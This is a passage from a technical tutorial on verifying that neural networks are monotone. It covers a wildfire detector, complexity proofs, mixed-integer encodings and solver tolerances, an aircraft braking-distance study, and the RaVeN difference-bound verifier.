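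Two copies of this network would have up to 2,500 pixel values as inputs. The researchers reduced the problem to a single number by working with one recorded background b and one fire pattern t at a time. They put a linear layer in front of the network,

L(s) = b + s·t,

which adds the fire to the current crop at intensity s and leaves the earlier crop unchanged. The combined network f(L(s)) has s as its only input.

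Full monotonicity in intensity would still compare two unknown values, s′ ≤ s″. Refaeli and colleagues fixed the lower one at the baseline s = 1 and computed its score in advance. The verifier then had to prove f(L(s)) ≥ f(L(1)) for all s between 1 and 2. Because f(L(1)) is a constant, this needs only one copy of the network.

They ran 2,011 queries, one for each background with its fire pattern. The verifier proved the property in 1,134 cases (56.4%) and found a counterexample in the other 877. Every query finished within five minutes on one processor. Queries took 226 seconds on average, with proofs averaging 237 seconds and counterexamples 212. Together they took about 126 hours of computing, but they are independent, so a cluster can run them in parallel.

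Each counterexample also disproves full monotonicity, because the score at some s above 1 is lower than at s = 1. The detector therefore violates full monotonicity on at least 43.6% of these backgrounds. Any drop in the score counts as a violation, however small, so a counterexample doesn't mean that the detector would miss the fire. The researchers are examining these cases to decide what data to add when they retrain the network.

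The proofs establish a weaker property than monotonicity, because they compare each intensity only with the baseline. Suppose the score is 0.6 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 1.5 and 0.7 at s = 2. The network passes because no score is below 0.6, even though the score drops from s = 1.5 to s = 2. Ruling out such drops would require two copies of f(L(s)), each with its own unknown intensity. Each proof also covers only one background and one fire pattern. The proofs do not apply to backgrounds outside the 2,011, fires with a different shape, or fires more than twice as bright as the baseline.

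Refaeli and colleagues also tested whether the score stays above a fixed threshold as four numbers vary: the fire's two position coordinates, its blur and its brightness. Each query had a GPU and a four-hour limit, but 1,251 of 2,011 queries remained unsolved. Part of the difficulty may come from the extra network that generates the blurred fire. The researchers trained this network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur function, so a proof about the combined network holds only for the imitation. Boetius and Leue's sorting network is exact, so it does not have this limitation.

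### How hard the problem is in the worst case

As stated earlier, checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The two-copy network explains why the problem is in co-NP, which is half of this result. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Here, the certificate lists which neurons are on and off in each copy. Once these are fixed, D is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether some ordered pair with that pattern has D > 0.

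In the running example with a = 2, if the second neuron is off for x′ and on for x″, then x′ ≤ 1, x″ ≥ 1 and D = x′ − (2 − x″) = x′ + x″ − 2. The largest value of D is 1, at (x′, x″) = (1, 2).

Wurm's 2025 paper on extracted rules uses this construction, with one network that runs both copies in parallel. Checking monotonicity is also at least as hard as any problem in co-NP. Wurm's 2026 paper proves this by turning a logical formula into a network that is monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false satisfies it. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete, so a fast monotonicity checker would give a fast algorithm for every problem in co-NP.

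The formula consists of m clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network gets one input zᵢ per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let clamp(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1), which limits a non-negative or negative number y to the range from 0 to 1. The network computes

- clamp(2zᵢ − 1) for each variable and clamp(1 − 2zᵢ) for its negation;
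- for each clause, the clamped sum of its three literals;
- g(z) = ReLU(S − (m − 1)), where S is the sum of the clause values.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, every clause has value 1 there, so S = m and g = 1. If no assignment satisfies it, g is 0 everywhere, including at inputs between 0 and 1. To see this, round each zᵢ to 0 or 1, with ½ rounded down. Some clause is false at the rounded input, so its three literals are also 0 at the original input. The clause therefore adds nothing to S, which is at most m − 1.

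The last step adds an input t between 0 and 1, the only monotone feature, and outputs

ReLU(g(z) − t).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 and the output is always 0, so the network is monotone. If some z satisfies the formula, then g(z) = 1, and raising t from 0 to 1 at that z lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Two examples with shorter clauses illustrate how this works. For the formula "p and not p", the clause values clamp(2z − 1) and clamp(1 − 2z) are never both positive, so S ≤ 1 and g = 0. For the formula "p", g(z) = clamp(2z − 1), so at z = 1 the output is 1 − t, which decreases as t increases.

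The construction needs the extra input t to cover the coordinatewise order. The proof in Wurm's 2025 paper uses a network much like g on its own, which is constant when the formula is unsatisfiable. But for the formula "p", g increases with z, so it is monotone even though the formula is satisfiable. Wurm's argument does work for the paper's more general orders Ax′ ≤ Ax″, because if A is the zero matrix, every input is at or below every other and only constant networks are monotone. The construction with t works for the coordinatewise order too, and it shows that one monotone feature and five layers are enough to make the problem hard.

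Wurm's conclusion that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness holds for the complexity class, but not necessarily for running time. Checking monotonicity takes two copies of the network, while certifying robustness around a given input takes one. If a solver's time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, doubling the neurons squares the time. The worst case also doesn't predict the time for a particular trained network, because the proof builds its hard networks from formulas.

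Networks with sigmoidal activations, such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), are harder still to check. They have no on/off pattern that makes the problem linear, so the certificate above does not apply. Wurm remarks that the same reduction shows their monotonicity problem is ∀ℝ-hard, or at least as hard as deciding whether a statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. The class ∀ℝ contains co-NP and may be larger. The co-NP upper bound applies only to activations with finitely many linear pieces, so a checker for sigmoidal networks may have to approximate the activation or give up completeness.

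### Comparing only pairs with a confident prediction

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) combines two copies of the network with an approximation of this kind. The paper considers classifiers that should give similar inputs the same class. Requiring this of every similar pair would force a single class on all inputs, so the requirement applies only when the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with confidence above a threshold κ. The network may still change its answer near the boundary between two classes, as long as its confidence there is low.

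Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities using exponentials. Marabou, the verifier they used, handles only piecewise linear functions, so they replaced the sigmoid inside softmax with 35 line segments. The error is negligible for two classes, but for three classes the computed confidence can be too low by about 0.17. To certify a three-class network at confidence κ, they therefore run the check at κ − 0.17. This keeps the check sound but can produce false counterexamples.

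They tested networks with at most 50 neurons. They proved that one trained on German credit data was robust for confidence thresholds above 0.75. For a COMPAS network, they required that changing a person's ethnicity not change a confident prediction. Marabou returned a counterexample in 26 seconds at a threshold of 0.99, and proved the property after almost three hours at 0.999. The counterexample's true confidence was 0.969, so the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999. Thresholds between those two values remain undecided.

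Many useful functions are monotone, so monotonicity can be satisfied without a confidence threshold. A lender could restrict the check to confident predictions to make it easier to pass, but the score could then decrease wherever the network is unsure. Athavale and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a network whose confidence never exceeds the threshold κ passes automatically because the check has no pairs to compare.

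## Exact checking with mixed-integer programming

Once we fix which neurons are on and off, the two-copy network is linear, so the difficulty is the number of possible on/off combinations. Mixed-integer linear programming leaves the choice of combination to a solver, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here, each of those variables is 0 if a neuron is off and 1 if it is on.

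### Encoding one neuron

Let z be the input to a neuron and y = ReLU(z) its output, and suppose z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Four linear constraints and one switch s describe the neuron exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, this gives y = z and z ≥ 0. The third constraint becomes y ≤ u, which always holds because z is never above u. If s = 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is never below l.

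Liu and colleagues get l and u by interval arithmetic. To find the largest value of z = w·x + b on a box, we set each feature with a positive weight to its upper limit and each feature with a negative weight to its lower limit. Reversing these choices gives the smallest value. Take Bollig's second network from earlier,

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07,

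with both features between 0 and 10. The inputs to its three neurons range over [0, 5.3], [−1, 11.3] and [−10.3, 10.3]. The first neuron is always on, so it needs no switch.

For a deeper network, we pass the intervals through the ReLU and repeat the calculation on the next layer. The resulting intervals always contain the true values but can be too wide, because the calculation ignores that all neurons share one input. For the running example with a = 1, it gives [−1, 2] for the output, but the true range is [0, 1].

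### The full program for two copies

For a network f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), the program that finds the largest violation is as follows.

Maximise v = Σᵢ cᵢ(y′ᵢ − y″ᵢ), subject to:

- x′ and x″ lie in the box, with x′ ≤ x″ on the monotone features and x′ = x″ on the free ones;
- z′ᵢ = wᵢ·x′ + bᵢ and z″ᵢ = wᵢ·x″ + bᵢ for every neuron i;
- y′ᵢ, z′ᵢ and s′ᵢ satisfy the four ReLU constraints, and so do y″ᵢ, z″ᵢ and s″ᵢ;
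- every s′ᵢ and s″ᵢ is 0 or 1.

The network is monotone exactly when the maximum is 0. Each further layer adds constraints of the same kind, with its z computed from the previous layer's y.

On Bollig's network, this program finds a larger fall in output than the spot checks did. The pair found earlier, (0, 9) and (4, 9), showed a fall of about 0.019. When both features are required to be monotone on the box from 0 to 10, the maximum of v is 0.859, at x′ = (10, 0) and x″ = (10, 10), where the outputs are 10.853 and 9.994. Nearly all of this fall occurs while x₂ is below 0.885, where the second neuron is still off. None of the three inputs that Bollig evaluates is in that corner.

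### Solving the running example by hand

Now take f_a with a = 0.5, which is monotone, so the true maximum of v is 0. The first neuron is always on and equals x. The second has input x − 1, with exact bounds l = −1 and u = 1. The program maximises

v = x′ − x″ − 0.5y′ + 0.5y″,

where y′ and y″ are the outputs of the second neuron in the two copies.

Solvers start with the linear relaxation, in which each switch may take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program, which they can solve quickly, and its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. The constraints y″ ≤ s″ and y″ ≤ x″ − s″ then allow y″ to reach x″/2, by setting s″ = x″/2. At x′ = x″ = 1, the relaxation sets y′ = 0 and y″ = 0.5, which gives v = 0.25. The two inputs are equal, but the relaxation allows the same neuron to have different outputs in the two copies.

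A bound of 0.25 doesn't prove monotonicity, so the solver branches, which means that it splits the problem in two by fixing a switch:

- If s″ = 0, then y″ = 0 and v = x′ − x″ − 0.5y′, which is at most 0.
- If s″ = 1, then y″ = x″ − 1. Since y′ ≥ x′ − 1, v is at most 0.5x′ − 0.5x″, which is again at most 0.

Solving three linear programs is enough to answer the question. The solver doesn't need to branch on s′, because maximising v already pushes y′ down to its correct value.

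Loose switching constants leave the final answer unchanged but weaken the starting bound. If we replace both −l and u with M = 10, the constraints become y″ ≤ 10s″ and y″ ≤ x″ − 1 + 10(1 − s″). At x″ = 1 and s″ = 0.5, they allow y″ = 5, and the relaxation gives v = 2.5, ten times the earlier bound. In general, the relaxation can overstate a ReLU's output by up to u·|l|/(u + |l|), which is 0.5 for the exact bounds and 5 for M = 10. Branching once removes the error here, but in a network with hundreds of neurons the errors add up, and the solver must branch many more times before its bound falls to 0.

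Even with exact bounds, the relaxation of the two-copy program is weak. For a between 0 and 2, its value on f_a is a/2, while the true maximum is 0 up to a = 1 and a − 1 above it. For negative a, the relaxation's value is |a|/2, although those networks have no negative weights and so pass even the simple sign check. Without branching, the relaxation therefore certifies that f_a is monotone only when a = 0.

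### Switching constants that are too small

If the slack constant is too small, the checker rejects some monotone networks but remains sound. A switching constant that is too small is more dangerous because it removes inputs from the search.

The largest violation of f_2 is 1, at the pair (1, 2). Suppose we keep l = −1 for the second neuron but set u to 0.5 instead of 1. With s = 1, the constraints y ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ x − 1 together require x ≤ 1.5. With s = 0, the constraints require x ≤ 1. Neither setting allows an input above 1.5, so the solver reports the pair (1, 1.5) and a violation of 0.5.

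In that case the solver still finds a violation, only a smaller one. For a network that goes wrong only above 1.5, the same mistake produces a false proof:

h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 1.5), for x between 0 and 2.

The output rises to 2 at x = 1.5 and then falls to 1.5 at x = 2. If the constant for the second neuron is 0.5 instead of 1, the program excludes every input above 1.5 and returns a maximum of 0. If several constants are too small, there can be no input that satisfies all the constraints. A checker that searches for a counterexample would then find none, even if the network is not monotone. We can test for this error by fixing x′ and x″ at known inputs and confirming that the constraints allow them and that the program reproduces the network's outputs, though this tests only the inputs we try. Setting the constants from interval arithmetic bounds avoids the problem,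 apart from rounding errors.

### Huge constants and solver tolerance

A very large M can lead a solver to accept wrong solutions, because solvers calculate with rounded numbers and allow small violations of the constraints. By default, the commercial solver Gurobi treats a variable as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number, and a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 10⁻⁶. Gurobi's documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the example x ≤ 10⁶y, which should force x to be 0 when the switch y is 0. But Gurobi also accepts y = 0.000009999 as 0, which allows x to reach 9.999. *Integrality Focus*, a page for users of the optimisation package AIMMS, describes the same effect as "trickle flow".

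In the running example with a = 0.5 and M = 10⁶ in both places, y″ can reach almost 10 when s″ is just below 0.00001. At x′ = x″ = 1, the solver could then report a violation of almost 5 even though the network is monotone. With the exact bound u = 1, the same error in the switch changes v by at most 0.000005.

This kind of false alarm is easy to detect, because we can run the network on the reported pair. A false proof is harder to detect because it gives us no pair to run. If a checker searches for a pair with v ≥ ε, it certifies the network when the solver reports "infeasible", so a wrong report of "infeasible" produces a false proof. Gurobi gives an example of how a solver can make this kind of error, using a linear program whose best value is about −4,497. After a script multiplied or divided the program's variables by random factors of up to 10⁸, the solver stopped almost at once and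 reported that the model was infeasible or unbounded.

To guard against small errors, the margin ε should be well above the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Gurobi recommends tight bounds on variables. Where these aren't available, it suggests indicator constraints, which state directly that y = 0 if s = 0, without any M. Indicator constraints can be more accurate but often take longer to solve. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes the more thorough remedy of replacing each number with a small interval and always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the interval contains the true value.

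### Minimising the slope

Liu and colleagues avoid the second copy by checking that the smallest slope is not negative. Their slope formula for a network with one hidden layer is linear in the switches, so for each monotone feature ℓ the solver has to

minimise Σᵢ cᵢwᵢℓsᵢ, subject to lᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢsᵢ, with x in the box and every sᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The program has one switch per neuron instead of two and needs no variables for the neurons' outputs. For f_a, where the first neuron is always on, the slope is 1 − a·s. For a ≥ 0 its minimum is 1 − a, and the linear relaxation gives the same value. The relaxation therefore certifies every a from 0 to 1 without branching, while the relaxed two-copy program certified only a = 0 in this range.

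Loose constants also weaken the relaxation. As M grows, the constraints tie the switches less closely to x, and the relaxed minimum falls towards the sum of the negative products cᵢwᵢℓ. In that limit, the relaxation can verify monotonicity only for networks in which every product is non-negative, which we can check without a solver.

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained would fail such a sign check. They counted the paths from a monotone input to the output in four networks and found that between 28% and 43% had a negative product of weights. (They also describe the sign check as testing that the product of the two weight matrices has no negative entry. But each entry is a sum over all hidden neurons, so a negative path can hide behind a positive one. For 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x), the entry is 2 − 1 = 1, yet the output falls between x = 0 and x = 1.)

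### False alarms where a neuron's input is zero

The slope formula can give a false slope where a neuron's input is exactly 0, and the program adds further false alarms at such points because its constraints allow both s = 0 and s = 1 there. Liu and colleagues present these constraints as equivalent to the rule that a neuron is on when its input is at least 0.

Consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, which is 0 everywhere. At x = 0, the solver may turn the first neuron off and the second one on, which gives a slope of −1. Bollig's exact maximum network,

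ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

fails for the same reason. If x₂ = 0 and x₁ is positive, the solver can turn off both of the last two neurons, and the slope in x₂ is then −1. The rule itself would turn both on and give a slope of 1. The two-copy program accepts both networks, because a neuron with input 0 has output 0 whichever way its switch is set.

Such false alarms cannot occur at a point inside the box if the neurons with input 0 there have linearly independent weight vectors. We can then step away from the point in a direction that makes each of these inputs positive or negative as we choose. Every on/off pattern at the point therefore belongs to a real region next to it, and the negative slope is genuine. The two examples are unusual in containing neurons with identical or opposite weights, so some patterns occur nowhere nearby.

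Networks without constants bᵢ are more prone to this problem because all their neurons have input 0 at x = 0. If the box contains that point, the solver can choose any pattern there, so the program accepts only networks that pass the sign check on products. Running the two-copy program determines whether a suspicious result of this kind is correct.

### Smooth activations

Neither program applies directly to smooth activations such as softsign, z/(1 + |z|). Ducoffe (2022) states in the Airbus slides *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that exact verification works only for piecewise linear activations, but that avionics code commonly uses softsign.

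Liu and colleagues extend their method by dividing the range of z into intervals and bounding the activation's derivative on each. They use the lowest derivative on the interval for neurons with a positive product cᵢwᵢℓ and the highest for those with a negative product. This gives a lower bound on the slope, so the check is sound but not complete.

For example, the function 2·softsign(x) − softsign(x) is increasing for x between 0 and 1, because it equals softsign(x). The derivative of softsign falls from 1 at x = 0 to 1/4 at x = 1, so with a single interval the lower bound on the function's slope is 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the function is increasing. With three equal intervals, the lowest of the three bounds is 2 × 9/16 − 1 = 0.125, which is enough to prove it. Each added interval requires more switches.

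### Deep networks, two layers at a time

With two or more hidden layers, the slope is no longer linear in the switches, because a path through the network contributes only if every neuron along it is on. Each term therefore contains a product of switches. Liu and colleagues consider giving each path its own 0/1 variable. For three hidden layers of 20 neurons, that adds 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 variables, and they conclude that a solver could not solve the problem in, say, an hour, even for a network this small.

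The blow-up comes from listing the paths, and we can avoid it by working backwards from the output. Let r be the slope of the output with respect to one neuron's output, and suppose r lies between R₁ and R₂. The slope passed back through that neuron is p = s·r, which four linear constraints express exactly:

- R₁s ≤ p ≤ R₂s
- r − R₂(1 − s) ≤ p ≤ r − R₁(1 − s)

This takes one switch per neuron, so the example needs 60, compared with 120 for the two-copy program. The bounds R₁ and R₂ are themselves switching constants and can become loose in deep networks.

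Liu and colleagues instead cut the network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately, so each mixed-integer program contains the switches of only one hidden layer. Interval arithmetic supplies the input range for each block. The first block must be monotone in the monotone features, and every later block must be monotone in all its inputs. If each block preserves the order, so does the whole network.

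Passing this test is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, because two blocks that each reverse the order preserve it when composed. For example, if two blocks each compute 1 − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], both are decreasing, but their composition returns x.

Wide intervals can also make the check reject a monotone network. Suppose the first block is f_1, which equals min(x, 1) on [0, 2], and the second is f_2. The first block's outputs lie between 0 and 1, where f_2 is increasing, so the whole network computes min(x, 1) and is monotone. But interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 2] for those outputs, and f_2 decreases between 1 and 2, so the check rejects the second block. To keep such rejections rare, Liu and colleagues train every block to be monotone, which narrows the choice of networks.

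### How long the solver takes

Liu and colleagues timed the check of a two-layer block on COMPAS networks, averaging over three networks of each size. With 100 neurons in the first layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a machine with 48 cores. They consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 integer variables.

The solver can sometimes stop early. As it branches, it keeps a lower bound on the smallest slope, and once that bound reaches 0, the network is certified, even if the exact minimum is still unknown. In the two-copy program, an upper bound on v serves the same purpose. The solver can also stop if it finds a counterexample.

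The number of 0/1 variables is only a rough guide to solving time. *Monotone-Value Neural Networks* (2021) solved allocation problems with ordinary ReLU networks and with networks that are monotone by construction and bound each neuron's output above as well as below. The upper bound doubles the number of 0/1 variables, but the solver was faster on the monotone networks, and the difference grew with network size. The paper suggests that monotone functions are more regular, or that the solver exploits the restrictions on the networks' weights. The result may not carry over to checking monotonicity, because these programs optimised a network's output instead.

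Large networks remain a problem for general-purpose solvers. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) addresses this with a method that reuses partial results. When the search proves that a combination of switch settings contains no counterexample, the method adds a constraint that rules out that combination in other branches.

### An aircraft's braking distance

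In the aircraft-industry study *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (2022), Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues used exact checking on a small network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The network has 15 inputs, 13 discrete and 2 continuous, and two hidden layers with 30 and 29 ReLU neurons. The estimated distance must not fall when the brakes get worse, a requirement the network does not always meet.

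Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), explains how the brake states are ordered. Each of the four brakes is in one of five modes, which engineers rank from best to worst as normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One brake state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. Ten of the network's inputs encode the brake state, as the number of brakes in each mode and the difference between the left and right sides. Raising one of these inputs alone usually produces an impossible brake state, so the coordinatewise order is not useful here. The researchers therefore listed all 225 brake states that the inputs can distinguish and found 10,800 pairs in which the second state is worse.

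For each pair of brake states, they gave the solver a two-copy program in which the other five inputs were equal in both copies. Because the discrete inputs take only their real values, the check avoids the false alarms that a slope test can raise between levels. The solver had to answer up to two questions:

- Is there a case in which the better brakes get a distance longer by at least ε? If not, the requirement holds throughout the region, up to that margin.
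- If there is, is there also a case in which the order is correct? If not, the network violates the requirement throughout the region. Otherwise it does so only in part.

They then divided the partly violating regions and repeated the questions, first splitting by the remaining discrete inputs and then by ever smaller intervals of the two continuous inputs. The share of regions with violations throughout is a lower bound on the extent of the violations, and adding the share of partly violating regions gives an upper bound.

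| Round | Regions in the full partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The first round certified more than 88% of the brake-state pairs for every setting of the other inputs. After five rounds, the violating share was between 1.39% and 1.61%. The analysis took less than ten hours with Gurobi on an eight-core laptop. The solver skipped regions that earlier rounds had settled, so, judging by the table, it had to examine somewhat over 900,000, or about 25 a second.

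The percentages weight every region equally, so they don't measure how often an aircraft would encounter a violation in service. They also don't measure how far the estimate falls, which Vidot proposes to calculate in later work. The thesis also suggests tighter switching constants, since the program used one large M for both bounds.

A list of the regions where the network violates monotonicity is still useful. Vidot argues that a system can be certifiable for aviation if a conventional function takes over wherever the network is unreliable, which requires knowing where those regions are. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, expect that future regulations may require formal verification of monotonicity in some cases.

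Exact methods take much longer when there are many regions and the network is larger. Ducoffe reports times for checking the local robustness of three collision-avoidance networks on 304,000 boxes of inputs. For one network, a complete method took 198 hours. An incomplete method proved 74% of the boxes safe in 15 minutes, which would leave 26% for the exact solver.

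## Faster checks that bound differences and slopes

An exact solver may have to check many on/off combinations before it certifies a network. A faster checker computes bounds that hold for every combination at once. The checker is sound, but it rejects some monotone networks because its bounds are loose. How many it rejects depends largely on which quantity it bounds.

### Why separate bounds on the two copies fail

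Take the running example with a = 0.5, which is monotone:

f_0.5(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −0.5 and 2. The same interval applies to both copies of the network. These bounds therefore allow f(x′) = 2 and f(x″) = −0.5, a violation of 2.5, although the true maximum of v is 0.

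Tighter intervals don't solve the problem, because even the exact range of the output, [0, 1.5], allows v = 1.5. The ordered pairs include those with x′ = x″, and if we know only that both outputs lie in the same interval, the bound on v is the interval's width, which is 0 only if the output is constant.

Cutting the domain into short pieces makes the intervals narrower but never reduces their width to 0. With pieces of length 1/150, interval arithmetic can show that f_0.5 never falls by more than 0.01. This takes 300 pieces and 45,150 ordered pairs of pieces for a network with one input and two hidden neurons. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of features.

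### Carrying the difference through the layers

Separate intervals for x′ and x″ don't capture the fact that the two inputs may be close together. We can keep this information by starting from the difference d = x″ − x′, which is never negative, and working out how much each neuron's value can change when the input rises by d. On a box, we only need to raise one monotone feature at a time, so d can be a single number.

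The weighted sum in front of each neuron is easy to handle. If a neuron receives z = Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ + b, then

z″ − z′ = Σⱼ wⱼ(y″ⱼ − y′ⱼ).

The constant b cancels. To bound this sum from below, we use the lower bound of each difference with a positive weight and the upper bound of each difference with a negative weight.

For the ReLU, write δ = z″ − z′. There are three cases:

- If the neuron is on for every input in the domain, its output changes by exactly δ.
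- If it is off for every input, its output does not change.
- If it may be on or off, its output changes by an amount between 0 and δ, because ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input.

The last rule also works when δ is negative, in which case the change lies between δ and 0.

In f_0.5 on [0, 2], the first neuron is always on, so it rises by exactly d. The second may be on or off, so it rises by between 0 and d. The output therefore satisfies

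f(x″) − f(x′) ≥ d − 0.5d = 0.5d,

which proves that the network is monotone. For any a between 0 and 1, the same steps give a rise of at least (1 − a)d, so they certify every monotone network in this range without branching. The relaxed two-copy program of the previous section certified only a = 0.

The bounds must be multiples of d rather than fixed numbers, because the proof relies on subtracting terms that contain the same d. If we record only that d lies between 0 and 2, each neuron's change also lies between 0 and 2, and these bounds would allow the output to fall by as much as 0.5 × 2 = 1.

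### Splitting the domain

On the wider domain [−1, 2], the first neuron may be on or off as well. Its change then lies between 0 and d, and the rules give only

f(x″) − f(x′) ≥ 0 − 0.5d = −0.5d.

The network is monotone, but this bound doesn't prove it. The rules treat the two neurons as independent, so they allow the second to rise while the first stays at 0. This can't happen, because the second neuron is on only when x is above 1, where the first is on too.

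Splitting the domain at 0 fixes the proof. On [−1, 0], both neurons are off and the output does not change. On [0, 2], the output rises by at least 0.5d, as before. A pair with x′ < 0 < x″ needs no separate check, because the first piece gives f(x′) ≤ f(0) and the second gives f(0) ≤ f(x″).

The same method certifies Bollig's exact maximum network, which the simple sign check rejects:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

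Raising x₁ by d can only raise the first neuron and leaves the others unchanged. Raising x₂ by d lowers the first neuron by at most d. If x₂ stays above 0, the second neuron rises by exactly d and the third stays off, so the total change is at least 0. If x₂ stays below 0, the third neuron falls by exactly d, which raises the output by d because that neuron is subtracted, so the total change is again at least 0. One split at x₂ = 0 is therefore enough.

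Splitting the box doesn't always work, however. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0 everywhere, but the line x₁ = x₂ passes through some pieces however small we make them. In those pieces, each neuron may be on or off, and the rules allow the output to fall by up to d. The checker would have to split on whether the neurons are on or off, as an exact solver does.

### Linear difference bounds in RaVeN

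Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), turned this idea into a general verifier called RaVeN. Its central part, DiffPoly, bounds three quantities for every neuron: its value in the first copy, its value in the second, and the difference between them. Each quantity has numerical lower and upper bounds, and linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier neurons and their differences. To get the numerical bounds, DiffPoly replaces each neuron in a linear bound with that neuron's own linear bound, working back layer by layer to the input. Terms in d can then cancel, as they did above.

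In a network with two or more hidden layers, the sign of a difference δ may be unknown. Suppose f_0.5 on [−1, 2] feeds another ReLU, and d is at most 1. The input of this new neuron may then change by anything from −0.5 to 1. For a change δ between L and U, with L < 0 < U, DiffPoly uses two straight lines:

L(U − δ)/(U − L) ≤ ReLU(z″) − ReLU(z′) ≤ U(δ − L)/(U − L).

With L = −0.5 and U = 1, these lines allow the neuron's output to change by up to ⅓ in either direction even when δ = 0, although equal inputs must produce equal outputs. This is a milder form of the weakness of separate intervals, and it can prevent a proof.

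RaVeN combines all these bounds in one linear program. The bounds on differences improve the relaxed two-copy program considerably. For f_0.5 on [0, 2], that relaxation had a false violation of 0.25 at x′ = x″ = 1, where it gave the second neuron the outputs 0 and 0.5. The constraint y″ − y′ ≤ x″ − x′ rules this out, because x″ − x′ is 0 there. On [−1, 2], the linear program still allows a false fall of 0.25 from x′ = 0 to x″ = 0.5, so that domain has to be split too.

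Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the gain on a different property, robustness to a universal perturbation, which is a single change that an attacker adds to several inputs. For a network with two hidden neurons and two inputs, they try to prove that no such change makes the network misclassify both inputs. Each method computes a minimum, and the proof succeeds if that minimum is at least 0. A method that relates the copies of the network only at the input layer gives −5.306. Encoding every layer, but bounding the ReLUs of each copy separately, raises the minimum to −1.564. Adding the difference constraints raises it to 0, which completes the proof.

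The gain is also large on real networks. For one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Banerjee and colleagues could prove 37% accuracy under a universal perturbation with the difference constraints, compared with 15% without them.

In the worst case, the time for a DiffPoly analysis grows with the cube of the number of neurons, while the time for an exact search can grow exponentially. RaVeN uses some integer variables, but only to express the required output condition, so their number does not depend on the size of the network. Checking monotonicity requires no integer variables, and DiffPoly can do it without a solver.

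DiffPoly also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. If δ is positive and the activation's derivative stays between m₁ and m₂ over the neuron's input range, the output difference is between m₁δ and m₂δ. For ReLU, m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, which gives the earlier rule.

### How RaVeN performed on monotonicity

Banerjee and colleagues tested monotonicity on two small networks. Both tests varied one feature by up to ε and left the others fixed, so the proofs are local and don't cover the whole domain.

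The first network used the Boston Housing dataset, which has 12 features that describe housing and a price to predict. It was a ReLU network with 312 parameters, and its training already encouraged monotonicity. The researchers checked one feature at 98 test inputs and compared DiffPoly with the exact method of Liu and colleagues:

| Range ε | Exact method | DiffPoly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 of 98 | 96 of 98 |
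| 20 | 98 of 98 | 95 of 98 |
| 30 | 98 of 98 | 95 of 98 |

The exact method proved every case, so DiffPoly's two or three failures are false alarms. DiffPoly took 0.02 seconds, while the exact method took 0.25. This saves little time in absolute terms because the network is small enough to check exactly anyway.

The second network had two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons. The researchers trained it without requiring monotonicity on Adult, a dataset for predicting a person's income level, and checked five features. For this network, they compared against Pasado, an earlier monotonicity verifier for tanh networks. To tighten the bounds, they split the input region ten times before running RaVeN and DiffPoly.

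For small ε, Pasado verified 94% of the features on average and RaVeN 92%. At ε = 4, RaVeN verified 66% and Pasado 2%. RaVeN took 4.23 seconds on average and Pasado 36.70. DiffPoly alone took 0.87 seconds and verified about as much as Pasado.

No exact method checked the Adult network, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 34% are real violations rather than false alarms. We can't infer the answer from the high rates on Boston Housing, because that network was trained to be monotone.

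### Other ways to tighten the comparison

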